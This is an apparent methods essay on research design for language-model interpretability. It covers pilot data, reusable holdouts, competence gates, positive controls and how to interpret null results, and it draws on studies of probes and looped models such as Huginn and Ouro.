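Thomas and colleagues needed only the models' text output. Interpretability researchers need internal states, so unless they work for the company that made the model, they need one with open weights. The ten-day wait is a poor guide to how soon a suitable open-weight model will appear. For a study of looped models such as Ouro, the wait could be much longer. A researcher who works with small models can also get a new model by training one from a new seed after registering, though its design will be the same as before.

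The procedure also needs more adaptation than a prompt, which works on any chat model. A probe fitted to one model's states does not work on another's, and layer 14 may have a different role in the next model or not exist. The registration therefore has to contain rules instead of fixed settings, such as "use the layer 60% of the way up" and "refit the probe on these 2,000 prompts". If the test then fails, the claim may be wrong, or the rule may have picked the wrong layer.

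The protocol also fits only some claims. The claim "Qwen2.5-7B works out the country before the capital" is about one fixed set of parameters, so results on new cities or wordings could refute it, but results from a later model could not. A future model is the right test for a general claim, such as that open-weight chat models of this size usually work out the country first. The protocol should carry over to interpretability for general claims like this, but Thomas and colleagues tested it only on two yes-or-no labelling tasks.

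### Three ways to treat pilot material

Researchers often decide on a strict division only after they have used some of the data. Three preprints from 2026 dealt with this in different ways.

Gao and colleagues reported results on a test set in the first version of their preprint. For the next version, they reclassified that set as validation data and drew a new test set. For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, they drew 1,000 from the 6,032 they had not used in earlier analyses. For the maths task, they had already used the official test problems, so they drew from the official training problems, which may be more familiar to the models. A third dataset had no unused items left, so they reused its test items and disclosed this.

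This is the cleanest of the three approaches, though Gao and colleagues report that short trial runs of the code had already read the first four items of the new test sets. They did not register their plan with an outside registry, so readers depend on the project's own archive for the dates.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up a task or calls the model several times. Gringras used an engineering pilot on about 5% of the cases only to check the software, and discarded its data. Gringras used separate exploratory runs, with 50 cases per condition, to form the hypotheses for a second phase, which was registered separately. The registered plan called for a fresh sample, but all 600 items in the second phase were also in the main dataset.

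Gringras acknowledges that the exploratory runs "reduce the predictive novelty" of the second phase. The preprint does not report the registered tests for this phase and presents its results as purely descriptive. That label is right because the second phase is no longer a confirmatory test, even with the overlap disclosed. The disclosure does keep readers from counting the phase as an independent replication on new items.

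*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* included its pilot data in the final sample and checked whether they inflated the result. It compared how well Jev and GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity from a written explanation of that neuron. In a pilot on 40 neurons, Jev did better on 24, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.27). After settling on the test, the study added 360 neurons. Jev did better on 232 of these (64%), a slightly higher share than in the pilot (60%), so including the pilot did not inflate the overall result of 256 out of 400. All the neurons come from GPT-2 XL, so the new ones support a claim about that model's neurons only.

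Keeping pilot data in the final analysis can do more harm when the pilot was used to choose among options. Suppose a researcher pilots 12 model–task pairs with no real effect, picks the best one and extends its sample tenfold. With the pilot data included, a one-sided test at the 5% level will give a false positive about 12% of the time, even though the pilot makes up only a tenth of the sample. Leaving the pilot data out brings the rate back to 5%. In a design like this, the 360-neuron result should therefore be the main one, with the 400-neuron result as a supplement.

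### How repeated looks use up a test set

Even a properly separated test set loses its value if the researcher keeps consulting it. Suppose 200 test items have yes-or-no labels set by coin toss. A researcher tries 100 probes that guess at random, and learns only the accuracy of each. The researcher then reverses the answers of every probe that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The probes now average about 52.8% accuracy on these 200 items, and the majority vote will be right on about 71% of them, but it will be right on only 50% of new items.

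The best single probe would reach only about 60%, so the usual correction for picking the best of 100 would not cover this case. The researcher used all 100 scores to build the final probe, and each score contained a little information about the labels. Real researchers do something similar when they keep each change to a prompt, layer or probe that raises the test score.

Repeated use of a test set does no such harm if the researcher settled every analysis beforehand. Gao and colleagues evaluated many trained models on the same final test sets, once per completed run, following a plan they had already written. After seeing the main results, they designed further experiments and labelled those exploratory, because the results had influenced what they chose to try.

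### The reusable holdout

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) deals with the general problem of choosing each analysis in light of earlier answers. For test sets in particular, Dwork and colleagues offer an algorithm called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The researcher has full access to the training set but can consult the test set, or holdout, only through the algorithm:

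1. The researcher submits a question, such as how accurate a certain probe is.
2. The algorithm computes the answer on both sets and checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison.
3. If they do not, it returns the training answer, and the researcher learns little more than that the two sets agree.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

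The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any one holdout item. Replacing a single item would change the probability of any given set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε = 2*B*/(σ*n*), *B* is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and *n* is the number of holdout items. This property is called differential privacy. When the answers barely depend on individual items, a researcher cannot use them to fit a probe to the quirks of those items.

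The guarantee is useful only for large test sets. With a budget of 10 and noise of about two percentage points (σ = 0.02), the factor is 1.1 for 10,000 items but 148 for 200, the number of test items in *Before the Word*. Someone also has to keep the researcher from seeing the holdout, which is difficult when the dataset is public.

Interpretability researchers who can generate prompts will usually find it simpler to write a new test set. A reusable holdout would be most valuable for data they cannot replace, such as the dataset Gao and colleagues had used up, which has 100 human judgements per item. But their test set had only 400 items, for which the factor would be 12. A large reusable holdout can still help during a pilot, when the researcher has to compare many options, while the test set stays sealed for the confirmatory test.

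## Setting the selection criteria and running the pilot

Researchers use the pilot to decide which model–task pairs enter the confirmatory test. A neutral selection criterion measures something a pair can have whether or not the explanation is true, such as the model's accuracy on the task. An effect-based criterion measures the predicted effect, such as whether a probe finds one running total at an earlier layer than the next. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking whether the same pairs would still pass if the explanation were wrong. If they would, the criterion is neutral.

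### Neutral criteria

Five neutral criteria are useful in most interpretability pilots:

- The model can do the task. For the experiment on cities and capitals, Merin started with 1,083 cities and kept 1,038 for which Qwen2.5-7B gave both the right country and the right capital.
- The scores have room to move. If a model already answers every question correctly, no intervention can improve it, and if it fails them all, none can make it worse.
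- The answers come in a format that a program can score reliably.
- The task has no shortcut. If the right option in a two-choice question is usually the longer one, a model can score well without the computation that the researcher wants to study.
- The instrument works on a case where the answer is known.

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of the second criterion. The preprint is about a small robot-control model that can hand over to a larger one when a probe on its internal states predicts failure. Chen tried four suites of simulated tasks and chose one where the small model succeeded about 33% of the time and the large model about 95%. That left many failures that a handover could prevent, whether or not the probe timed it well.

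The same project shows why the instrument needs its own check. The first version of the probe predicted failure no better than chance. It was reading a part of the model whose recorded values stayed the same throughout an episode. Chen moved the probe and added a test that the recorded values change from step to step. This test is neutral because passing it does not depend on whether the values predict anything. Researchers should run it whatever the first result is, since they are more likely to search for bugs when a result disappoints them.

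A researcher should check whether the model uses shortcuts, for example by deleting the question and leaving only the answer options. If the model still beats chance, it can infer some answers from the options alone. Rejecting a task-model pair because a probe finds no intermediate result would be an effect-based choice, even if the researcher calls it a check for shortcuts.

A seemingly neutral criterion can favour the predicted effect if the researcher applies it to only one condition. Suppose a researcher predicts that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and keeps only the questions that a model gets right when it answers directly. These questions tend to suit direct answers, so longer reasoning is more likely to lower accuracy on them than to raise it. Selecting questions by their average accuracy across both conditions avoids most of this bias, because the average of two scores is nearly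 uncorrelated with their difference when both scores vary about equally.

Neutral criteria also narrow the claim, but the researcher can state the limit in advance. For example, the findings of a study with a competence gate apply only to models that can do the task.

### Selecting on the predicted effect

An effect-based criterion is defensible when the claim is only that a mechanism exists somewhere, or when the main question presupposes the effect. For instance, a researcher who wants to know whether models use an intermediate result has to intervene on task-model pairs where one exists. In both cases, the researcher needs to use fresh data for the confirmatory test and report how many pairs they tried.

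A researcher who selects task-model pairs on pilot data loses any estimate of how common the effect is. Suppose a mechanism exists in 4 of 20 pairs, and the pilot detects it 80% of the time where it exists and 5% of the time where it does not. On average, 3.2 real cases and 0.8 false ones go forward. If the confirmatory test has the same error rates, it succeeds in an average of 2.6 of the 4 pairs tested, or 65%. A reader who sees only the tested pairs would conclude that the mechanism exists in most pairs, although the true share is 20%.

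### A pilot with both kinds of criteria

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, predicted that longer written reasoning makes language models worse at questions that nobody can settle, such as which two powers will sign the first binding treaty on AI safety. On most of these questions, the model is right if it chooses "cannot be determined". The pilot gave Mistral-7B-Instruct eight such questions, one multiplication problem and one probability problem. The model answered each of them three times at each of five reasoning lengths, which made 150 responses. Bogdan had set four criteria:

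| Criterion | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertainty score, based on how much the answers vary, is higher for the eight unsettled questions than for the two controls | Neutral | 0.37 for the unsettled questions, 0.40 for the controls |
| The automatic count of reasoning steps agrees with human coders (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.7) | Neutral | Kappa of 0.80, but with another language model as the judge |
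| At least 90% of responses can be graded | Neutral | The program found an answer in all 150 |
| At least one of the eight unsettled questions shows the predicted decline | Effect-based | Passed |

The uncertainty score missed its target for two reasons. Mistral answered "cannot be determined" every time on some unsettled questions, so its answers did not vary. It also got 47 × 83 right only once in 15 attempts, and its wrong answers varied widely. Bogdan redefined the score and planned to go ahead once the change was on record, without a second pilot to test the new version. In the confirmatory study, Bogdan sorted the questions by category instead of by score. The pilot also showed that competence mattered, which led Bogdan to use six easy multiplication problems as controls.

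The effect-based criterion was so lenient that it could hardly affect the selection. Bogdan did not define a decline numerically. If each of the eight questions had a 20% chance of seeming to show a decline, at least one would seem to show it 83% of the time. Bogdan counts three successes, but describes only two clear declines and a third question on which longer reasoning helped. The preprint treats this criterion as descriptive, and failing it would have led to an investigation but not necessarily a change of plan.

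The choice of models fell outside the four criteria and mattered more. The registered minimum was five open-weight models. Bogdan added two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, because a feasibility check before the main data collection had found the predicted effect "cleaner" on capable models. Including them made sense because the paper disputes a claim about capable models. But Bogdan also based the choice on the predicted effect, so the seven models are not a neutral sample.

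In the confirmatory study, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the unsettled questions by 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two commercial models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The two added models therefore do not seem to account for the result. Bogdan could have removed the doubt by reporting the five registered models as the main analysis and the other two separately.

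### How often a competence gate is wrong

A gate is a small test, so it has error rates. Suppose a model answers 16 two-choice questions and must get at least 70% right to pass. Since 70% of 16 is 11.2, it needs 12 correct answers. With 60 questions, it needs 42. The table shows how often models of different true accuracy pass.

| True accuracy | 16 items, 12 correct | 60 items, 42 correct |
|---|---|---|
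| 50% (guessing) | 4% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 17% | 7% |
| 70% | 45% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% |

The smaller gate rejects one in five models with a true accuracy of 80%. It rarely passes any single model that is guessing, but if a researcher screens 12 such models, at least one passes 38% of the time. With a 60-item gate, at least one of the 12 passes less than 2% of the time.

A model whose true accuracy equals the bar passes about half the time, however many items there are. A researcher who needs models with at least 70% accuracy therefore cannot get them by setting the bar at 70% and adding items. It is better to name two accuracies, one that should fail and one that should pass, and to put the bar between them. If *p*₀ is the accuracy that should fail and *p*₁ the one that should pass, the number of items is roughly

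*n* ≈ [(*z*₀√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₁√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *z*₀ and *z*₁ are 1.645 if each kind of error may occur 5% of the time. For accuracies of 60% and 80% the formula gives 54. It is an approximation, so the researcher should check the exact rates before settling on a number. With 60 items and a bar of 43, a 60% model passes 4% of the time and an 80% model 96%. Telling 70% from 80% with the same error rates takes about 200 items.

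These figures assume that the items are independent and that each model gets one attempt. Sixty versions of six problems may provide little more information than six independent items. If a model that fails the 16-item gate gets a second attempt on new items, the chance of passing rises from 4% to 8% for a model that is guessing, and from 45% to 70% for a model with 70% accuracy.

Passing scores also overestimate a model's true accuracy on average. For example, models with a true accuracy of 70% that pass the 16-item gate average 80% on those items. The researcher should therefore use new items to measure the accuracy reported in the paper.

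### Checking the instrument before trusting it

A competence gate shows that the model can do the task, but not that the researcher's instrument can detect how the model does it. Merin's preprint consists largely of checks on instruments. It began with a preregistered study of intermediate values, which included a sanity check of whether the probe could read, at the last token of the prompt, a digit copied from the question. The probe scored 40.8%, the same as always predicting the most common digit, so the study was unscorable.

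The digit was present in the state, and the ten-version comparison described earlier, which Merin ran on 137 sets of prompts, revealed it almost perfectly. More training data helped the ordinary probe only partly. With 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 0.52 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.31 on Ouro-2.6B, while the ten-version method reached 0.86 and 0.79 on the same test questions. In Ouro-1.4B, changing the digit moved the state only 5–7% as much as changing the question did, so differences between questions obscured the digit.

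The ten-version method also found information that the model did not need. It could read a number in an irrelevant sentence about park benches at 0.96–1.00, and a colour word in the same sentence at 0.99–1.00. This casts doubt on successful probes as well as failed ones, because if every input can be read at the last token, a probe that seems to read a sum may be reading the two numbers and adding them itself.

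### A test that failed its positive control

Merin therefore needed a test that could tell a computed value from a mixture of the inputs. The idea was to write each problem in two versions, one that requires the sum *a* + *b* and one that requires the difference *a* − *b*. A general mixture of the two numbers would make both the sum and the difference readable in either version. If the model computes the required value, the sum should be clearer in the addition problems and the difference clearer in the subtraction problems.

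Let *D*₊ be the sum's lead over the difference in addition problems, and *D*₋ the difference's lead over the sum in subtraction problems. The test statistic is their average, *I* = (*D*₊ + *D*₋)/2. If the model's states favour sums in every problem, *D*₊ rises and *D*₋ falls by the same amount, so the effect cancels out in *I*.

The first version measured these leads in probe accuracy. As a positive control, Merin used arithmetic problems in which Qwen2.5-7B writes an intermediate result *b*, which it did correctly in 91% of 12,000 prompts. The model must have the value ready one token before it writes *b*, yet *I* was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05. The probe could decode almost any function of the two numbers, so its accuracy could hardly be higher for the correct function than for the others.

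The second version measured leads in shares of variance. It first removed the variance that the separate input numbers could explain, then measured how much of the remainder each candidate value explained. To choose a threshold, Merin generated 420 artificial datasets that contained the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no computed value. The test statistic was *I* divided by *N*, the share of variance that the needed value explains. The largest ratio in the artificial data was 0.19, and Merin set the threshold at 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30.

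Merin ran the frozen test on new controls. A later step of the same kind of problem passed in Qwen2.5-7B, with a ratio of 0.65, and the original step passed in Mistral-7B, with a ratio of 0.48. None of the 420 new artificial datasets passed.

### How far a positive control reaches

Later checks showed that passing the variance test indicates only that an intermediate value is present. An intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it. Merin trained five small models from scratch on a task with a hidden intermediate value and established separately where the models used it. The test passed at those positions in all five models, and also at positions where the value was present but unused. One of 270 further artificial datasets also passed.

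The intervention had its own positive controls. It replaced the part of the state that encodes a value with the same part from another problem, after removing any overlap with the copied inputs. When applied just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote *b*, the replacement made the model write the other problem's *b* in 61% of pairs, while replacing a random part never did. Merin ran these controls only after the main experiments had found no value that the models used. Until then, a broken intervention could have explained the null results.

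These controls do not cover every form of the intervention. In the small models, removing the overlap sometimes left only 26–44% of the directions that encoded the value. With the overlap removed, the intervention detected the value in only three of five models, though all five certainly used it. In a fourth, the result indicated that the model did not use the value, although the intervention moved the answer in 97% of pairs when the overlap was kept. A positive control with a strong signal is little evidence that a test can detect a weak one, so the control and the test should match in signal strength and settings.

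These limits apply to the preprint's two applications. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B, the variance test detected *a* + *b* or *a* − *b* in the state, whichever the problem required. The signal accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variance and could equally be the final answer with the third number added back. It is unclear whether the model uses it. Merin also used the variance test to re-examine a claim by Kudo and colleagues that language models work out sub-answers only while writing their reasoning, but the results were inconclusive at every position.

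For problems answered without written reasoning, Merin then replaced the entire states of the five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the position that produces the answer with those from another problem. This produced the answer expected if the sub-answer were carried in at most 0.3% of pairs, while replacing the input number's own token did so in 88–90%. The result fits the claim for the sub-answer on its own, and it is convincing because the positive control used the same method on the same pairs.

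### Replacing a model that fails the gate

The original plan for validating the variance test named Qwen2.5-1.5B as the second model. It answered 78% of the problems correctly, below the required 80%, so Merin declared that control unscorable and the validation partial. Merin next considered Qwen2.5-3B, which failed its accuracy pilot, and then registered a new control on Mistral-7B. When Mistral-7B passed, Merin declared the test valid.

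Much of this was sound. Merin enforced a gate that the model had missed by two points, did not change the test or its passing threshold, registered the replacement control before running it, and reported both rejected models. Accuracy is also a neutral criterion. Merin never replaced a model after it failed the variance test, which would have been the serious error. If an instrument detects its target in only half of all models, a researcher who tries up to three models and keeps the first success will find one 88% of the time.

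Merin chose the replacement model after seeing the first results, with no rule for which model came next. This weakens the evidence, because a researcher in that position can pick a model in which they expect the test to succeed. The positive control supports the test in two models that do the task well but leaves open whether the test works in weaker ones. A fair report would describe a partial result in the first registered validation, followed by a success in a second.

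The following rule would have settled the matter beforehand:

1. The candidates for the second control, in this order, are Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B.
2. Each candidate answers the same 1,000 gate problems once, and none of these problems appears in the control itself. The first model with at least 800 correct answers becomes the control model.
3. Nobody runs the variance test on a model before it has passed the gate.
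4. If the control model then fails the variance test, the control has failed, and no other model replaces it.
5. If no candidate passes the gate, the control is unscorable and the test remains unvalidated beyond the first model.
6. The paper lists every candidate with its score.

A near miss such as 78% is more likely to occur by chance when there are fewer gate problems. A model whose true accuracy is 80% would score 78% or lower about one time in six on 400 problems, but almost never on several thousand. In either case, the rule should apply as written, because a researcher who can excuse near misses can also choose which ones to excuse.

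### Why pilot effects mislead about sample size

A small pilot is an unreliable basis for choosing the number of items in a study. Researchers commonly take the effect found in the pilot and calculate how many items would detect it 80% of the time, but a small pilot measures the effect poorly, and the required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the study needs about 87 items. A pilot with 25 items has a standard error of 0.2, so it could easily estimate the effect as 0.1 or 0.5, which would lead to a plan for 784 or 32 items, respectively.

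These errors do not balance out, because researchers drop projects that seem to need too large a sample. Albers and Lakens (2018) call this follow-up bias in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*. Suppose the researcher in the example goes ahead only if the pilot calls for 100 items or fewer. The pilots that lead to a study then show an average effect of about 0.45 instead of 0.3, and the resulting studies detect the true effect only about half the time.

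Chen ran a pilot with an effect-based criterion to decide whether to do the full run. The full run would go ahead only if handing over when the probe gave a warning rescued more failing episodes than handing over equally often at times chosen without the probe. The small model failed in 41 of the pilot's 56 starting situations. The effect was large enough to justify the full run of 700 episodes, in which the small model failed 646 times.

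In the full run, the probe-guided handover rescued 10.1% of those failures, compared with 4.6% for handing over without regard to the probe and 5.1% for handing over at random moments. The advantage was real but smaller than in the pilot. Chen attributes the pilot's higher figures to a small and easier set of episodes. The failure rates support this, at 73% in the pilot and 92% in the full run. The full run also went ahead only because the pilot had succeeded, so the advantage was likely to shrink somewhat even if the episodes had been equally hard.

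The smaller effect was not a problem because Chen had not used the pilot's effect to set the sample size. Chen chose 10 percentage points as the difference worth detecting and planned for at least 250 failures, preferably 400. The full run had more than 400, which helped it detect a difference only half as large as the one Chen had planned for. Planning around the smallest effect that would matter is usually safer than planning around the pilot's effect.

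Neutral measurements from a pilot can be just as unreliable. Chen chose the suite because the small model succeeded about 33% of the time and the large one about 95%, but in the full run their success rates were 8% and 36%. The small model's 92% failure rate was also outside the 20–70% range Chen had used to compare the suites. Researchers who use a pilot to choose among suites should therefore draw its episodes in the same way as the main run's, and specify in the plan what they will do if the success rates shift.

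### Fragile and opportunistic pilots

Pilots can go wrong in two ways that need different remedies. The use of a pilot is fragile if a second pilot of the same size could easily have led to a different decision, and opportunistic if the researcher decides how to use the results after seeing them.

Even an honest pilot can be fragile. Bogdan's uncertainty score had to separate eight questions from two, and one of those two was a multiplication problem that the model could not do. Choosing the better of two models on 16 items is also fragile. If their true accuracies are 75% and 80%, the weaker one comes out ahead about three times in ten. The solution is to use more items or make decisions that do not depend on small differences, such as admitting every model that clears the gate instead of only the best one.

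Suppose a researcher runs a study, finds nothing, calls it a pilot, adjusts the prompts and runs it again, repeating this until a run succeeds and then reporting that run as the study. With no real effect and up to five runs, the chance of a false positive is 23%, the same as for testing five independent pairs, even if each run uses many items and is carefully done. The researcher can prevent this by writing down, before each run, whether it is a pilot and which results will lead to which decisions. An outsider with that note and the data should then reach the same decision as the researcher.

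Merin's first two studies of Ouro-1.4B show how much depends on whether a study is labeled a pilot. In the first, the sum *a* + *b* had to beat its best rival by 0.15 but led by only 0.118. Merin then set a threshold of 0.025 for the second study, where the lead was 0.075. Had Merin called the first study a pilot and left it out, readers would have seen a lead three times the required size. The preprint instead reports the first study as inconclusive and states that the second passes the new threshold but would have failed the old one.

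## What a null pilot does to a trajectory interpretation

Merin's first study of Ouro-1.4B narrowly missed its threshold. Other pilots show no sign of the predicted pattern, and the researcher has to decide how much this counts against the hypothesis. This is easy to misjudge with trajectories, because every series of states has some length, direction and curvature. So a researcher who does not find the predicted pattern can nearly always find another one in the same data.

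*The Ignition Index* (2026) scores how abruptly information appears in a model's states. The looped model Huginn scored 111 across its layers, while ordinary models averaged 130. This low score prompted a second analysis across loops, where Huginn scored 235. The second score is exploratory because the choice to measure across loops followed a disappointing result, even though loops are a sensible place to look in a looped model. It also can't be compared with scores from ordinary models, which have no loops.

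### Behavioural and measurement nulls

In a behavioural null, the model cannot do the task, or the extra layers, loops or tokens do not improve its answers, so there may be no computation to find in the trajectory. In a measurement null, the model shows the expected behaviour, but the researcher does not find the predicted pattern in its states. Both kinds of null have several possible explanations.

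| Null | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model is incapable of the task | Try easier items, or let the model write out its steps |
| Behavioural | The task needs no intermediate steps | Compare items that need one operation with items that need two |
| Behavioural | The model has its answer before the extra computation starts | Score the answer after every layer or loop |
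| Behavioural | There are too few items to reveal a gain | Calculate the confidence interval around the gain |
| Measurement | The instrument is insensitive | Run a positive control in the same model, with a signal of similar strength |
| Measurement | There are too few items | Add an artificial effect of the smallest size that matters and count how often the test finds it |
| Measurement | The information is at another layer, loop or token | Search further pilot data, then test the new location on fresh data |
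| Measurement | The hypothesis is false | Rule out the other explanations, then intervene on the states where the effect should be |

The behavioural question comes first for the same reason a competence gate does, and because it is quicker to answer. Scoring answers after each loop takes an afternoon, while fitting and validating a probe can take weeks.

No single check proves a hypothesis false. A null result makes a hypothesis less likely as the researcher rules out other explanations for that result. A researcher who has not tested the instrument has ruled out very little, because an instrument can miss what is there, as a probe in Merin's preprint missed a copied digit.

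### How much a null pilot lowers the probability

Suppose a researcher gives a trajectory interpretation a 50% chance of being true. The pilot has 80% power, meaning that it would find the predicted pattern 80% of the time if the interpretation were true. Its false-positive rate is 5%. The pilot finds nothing. A true hypothesis gives this result 20% of the time and a false one 95% of the time, so the probability that the hypothesis is true falls to

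(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

A null from a weak pilot is barely evidence against the hypothesis. If the pilot had only 20% power, it would return a null 80% of the time even if the hypothesis were true, and a null would lower the hypothesis's probability only to 46%.

Suppose the researcher then runs a confirmatory test with 80% power after the stronger pilot, and the result is significant. A true hypothesis is 16 times as likely as a false one to give such a result (0.80 / 0.05), which raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 17% to 77%. A reader who doesn't know about the pilot would start at 50% and arrive at 94%, and so would put the chance of error at 6% instead of 23%.

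The researcher might instead try 12 further model–task pairs and report one that succeeds. If the hypothesis is false, there is still a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 succeeds, assuming the pairs are independent. Even if the search were certain to find a true effect, a success would be only about 2.2 times as likely under a true hypothesis as under a false one (1 / 0.46). It would raise the probability that the hypothesis is true from 17% to just 31%, so the paper could report a significant result for a hypothesis that is probably false.

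### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes the pilot's power is known. If there is an even chance that the probe cannot detect the pattern at all, a null result lowers the probability of the interpretation only from 50% to 38%. A positive control that resembles the target removes much of this doubt, which makes a null pilot more informative.

The calculation also assumes that the hypothesis is true of every pair or of none. Mechanisms differ between models, so a null in one pair is weaker evidence about the others than the calculation implies, and a later success elsewhere does not show that the mechanism exists in the first pair. The pilot and the confirmatory test may also share errors, because a mislabelled dataset or faulty probe can distort both results in the same way.

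More seriously, the 5% covers only chance. Wang (2026) points out in the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that a significant result cannot decide between hypotheses that predict the same result. Extra reasoning might help a model because of steps in its internal states, because of what it writes, or because it gets more computation. Asking a model to reason step by step changes all three. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit, so better answers alone do not show that the trajectory contains steps. If a rival explanation would produce the predicted pattern 40% of the time, a significant result with 80% power raises the probability from 50% to 67%, not to 94%.

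The starting figure of 50% is also a judgement. Wang argues that current evidence favours trajectories of internal states as the default explanation of reasoning. A researcher persuaded by this might start at 80% and would still be at 46% after the stronger null pilot. But Wang's argument is about reasoning in general, and it could be right even if a specific interpretation is wrong, such as that a model multiplies in one loop and adds in a later one. It therefore gives little reason to start that high for any particular trajectory.

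### The looped model Huginn

Huginn is an open-weight model with 3.5 billion parameters, designed to reason without writing out its steps. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat many times, and two closing layers. If the loops carry out a chain of reasoning, an intermediate result should appear in earlier loops than the final answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this order in problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7.

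They told the model to give only the answer and ran it with 16 loops. It solved 19% of 2,000 problems. From those it solved, they selected 67 in which the two results were different single digits. They turned the state at each loop into a ranking of possible next tokens, using both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the model's closing layers. They expected the 6 to climb the ranking first and the 7 to follow.

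Both climbed quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two changed places at around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer there, a hypothesis to test on new data.

More loops also helped little on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. Going from 4 to 32 loops raised accuracy from 3.11% to 4.93%, and going up to 256 loops did not raise it further. With 64 loops, Huginn scored 4.70% when it answered directly and 24.87% when it wrote out its reasoning.

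The study therefore contains both kinds of null, but on different tasks. The behavioural null is fairly precise. The gain of 1.8 percentage points is 24 of the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.3 points if the two runs are treated as independent. Extra loops are clearly no substitute for written reasoning on these word problems. This result does not show whether Huginn needs several loops for 2 × 3 + 1, but scoring the arithmetic answers after each loop would.

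The measurement null is harder to interpret because the readout depended heavily on the lens. At the last layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as digits. For the main analysis, Lu and colleagues paired each lens with the layer that best matched the model's final prediction. This avoided meaningless readouts, but it could favour the final answer over the intermediate result. They report that the other layers showed no sign of step-by-step reasoning either.

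The test is also limited by its comparison token, the word "the", which almost any digit should outrank in an arithmetic problem. An unrelated digit would have been a stricter comparison. The coda lens is a second limit because it shows what the model would output if it stopped looping, so it could miss a result that the model stores for later use.

A positive control could have addressed this. For example, the researcher could ask Huginn to write the intermediate result first, check that the lens detects it just before the model writes it, and then use the lens to look for it when the model answers directly. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the null resembles the pilot that lowers 50% to 17% or the one that lowers it to 46%.

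Lu and colleagues claim only limited evidence of step-by-step reasoning and say their tools may have missed it. They recommend activation patching, which *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes in detail. The researcher runs the model on a problem it solves and on an altered version it fails, then copies one internal state from the successful run into the failed run. If the model then gives the right answer, that state carries information the model needs.

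### Later findings on looped models

The choice of readout can easily produce a measurement null in a looped model. In their 2026 preprint *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid built a readout from the average effect that a small change in an earlier state has on a later one. When they fitted it to the final state of Ouro-2.6B, it gave only punctuation in the first three loops, as if nothing were happening there. Readouts fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop on.

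On Huginn, the readout worked across only about two loops, although the model carried content forward through all 16. In another of Wang and Reid's experiments, removing ten directions from a state had an effect, although removing only one seemed to have none. These results make it more plausible that the 2025 study's null measurement came from an insensitive instrument. However, that study used different lenses, and none of these results show that Huginn solves arithmetic in steps.

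Behavioural results also differ for other tasks and models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models and recorded when each settled on its final token. Only Huginn settled gradually. It had settled 33% of its answer tokens after one loop and reached 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt rose from 0.454 to 0.620 over the loops, so the loops are useful for this task, though predicting the wording of a maths problem is much easier than solving it.

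In six of the eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens were settled after the first loop, so a trajectory across the later loops mostly shows what happens after the model has settled on an answer. The two versions of Ouro trained for reasoning predicted prompts best after one or two loops on most datasets and then got worse. A researcher could discover this before fitting any probes, then choose a model and task in which later loops matter.

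States and scores can keep changing after the answer is settled, so movement is a poor sign of reasoning. Luo and Yu (2026) explain why in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Let *δₖ* be the change in candidate answer *k*'s score between an intermediate loop and the last one. The score difference between candidates *k* and *l* then changes by *δₖ* − *δₗ*, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. A lower-scoring candidate can also gain a lot on the leader without overtaking it if it started far enough behind.

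Luo and Yu found such changes in both Huginn and Ouro-1.4B. They also distinguish agreement with the final answer from accuracy, because an early answer can match a wrong final answer. The algebra holds for any set of scores, but the main measurements are exploratory because they come from 32 questions per benchmark that Luo and Yu had already inspected.

### Response length and the shape of a trajectory

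Some trajectory interpretations concern the shape of the path a model's states follow while it writes. A common measure is directness, the straight-line distance from the first state to the last divided by the length of the path. A direct path might seem to indicate purposeful reasoning, and a winding path might seem to indicate confusion.

But directness also depends on the number of steps. If a path has *n* steps of length 1 in random directions, its total length is *n*, but its end is only about √*n* from its start. Its directness, the ratio of that distance to the total length, is therefore about 1/√*n*, or 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Models usually write more on harder problems, so their paths would look less direct on those problems even if the steps themselves were no different.

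Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how much this matters. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). They compared six models trained for reasoning with similar models without that training. For each model and layer, they estimated how directness changes with the logarithm of response length, subtracted the part predicted by length, and correlated the remainder with problem difficulty.

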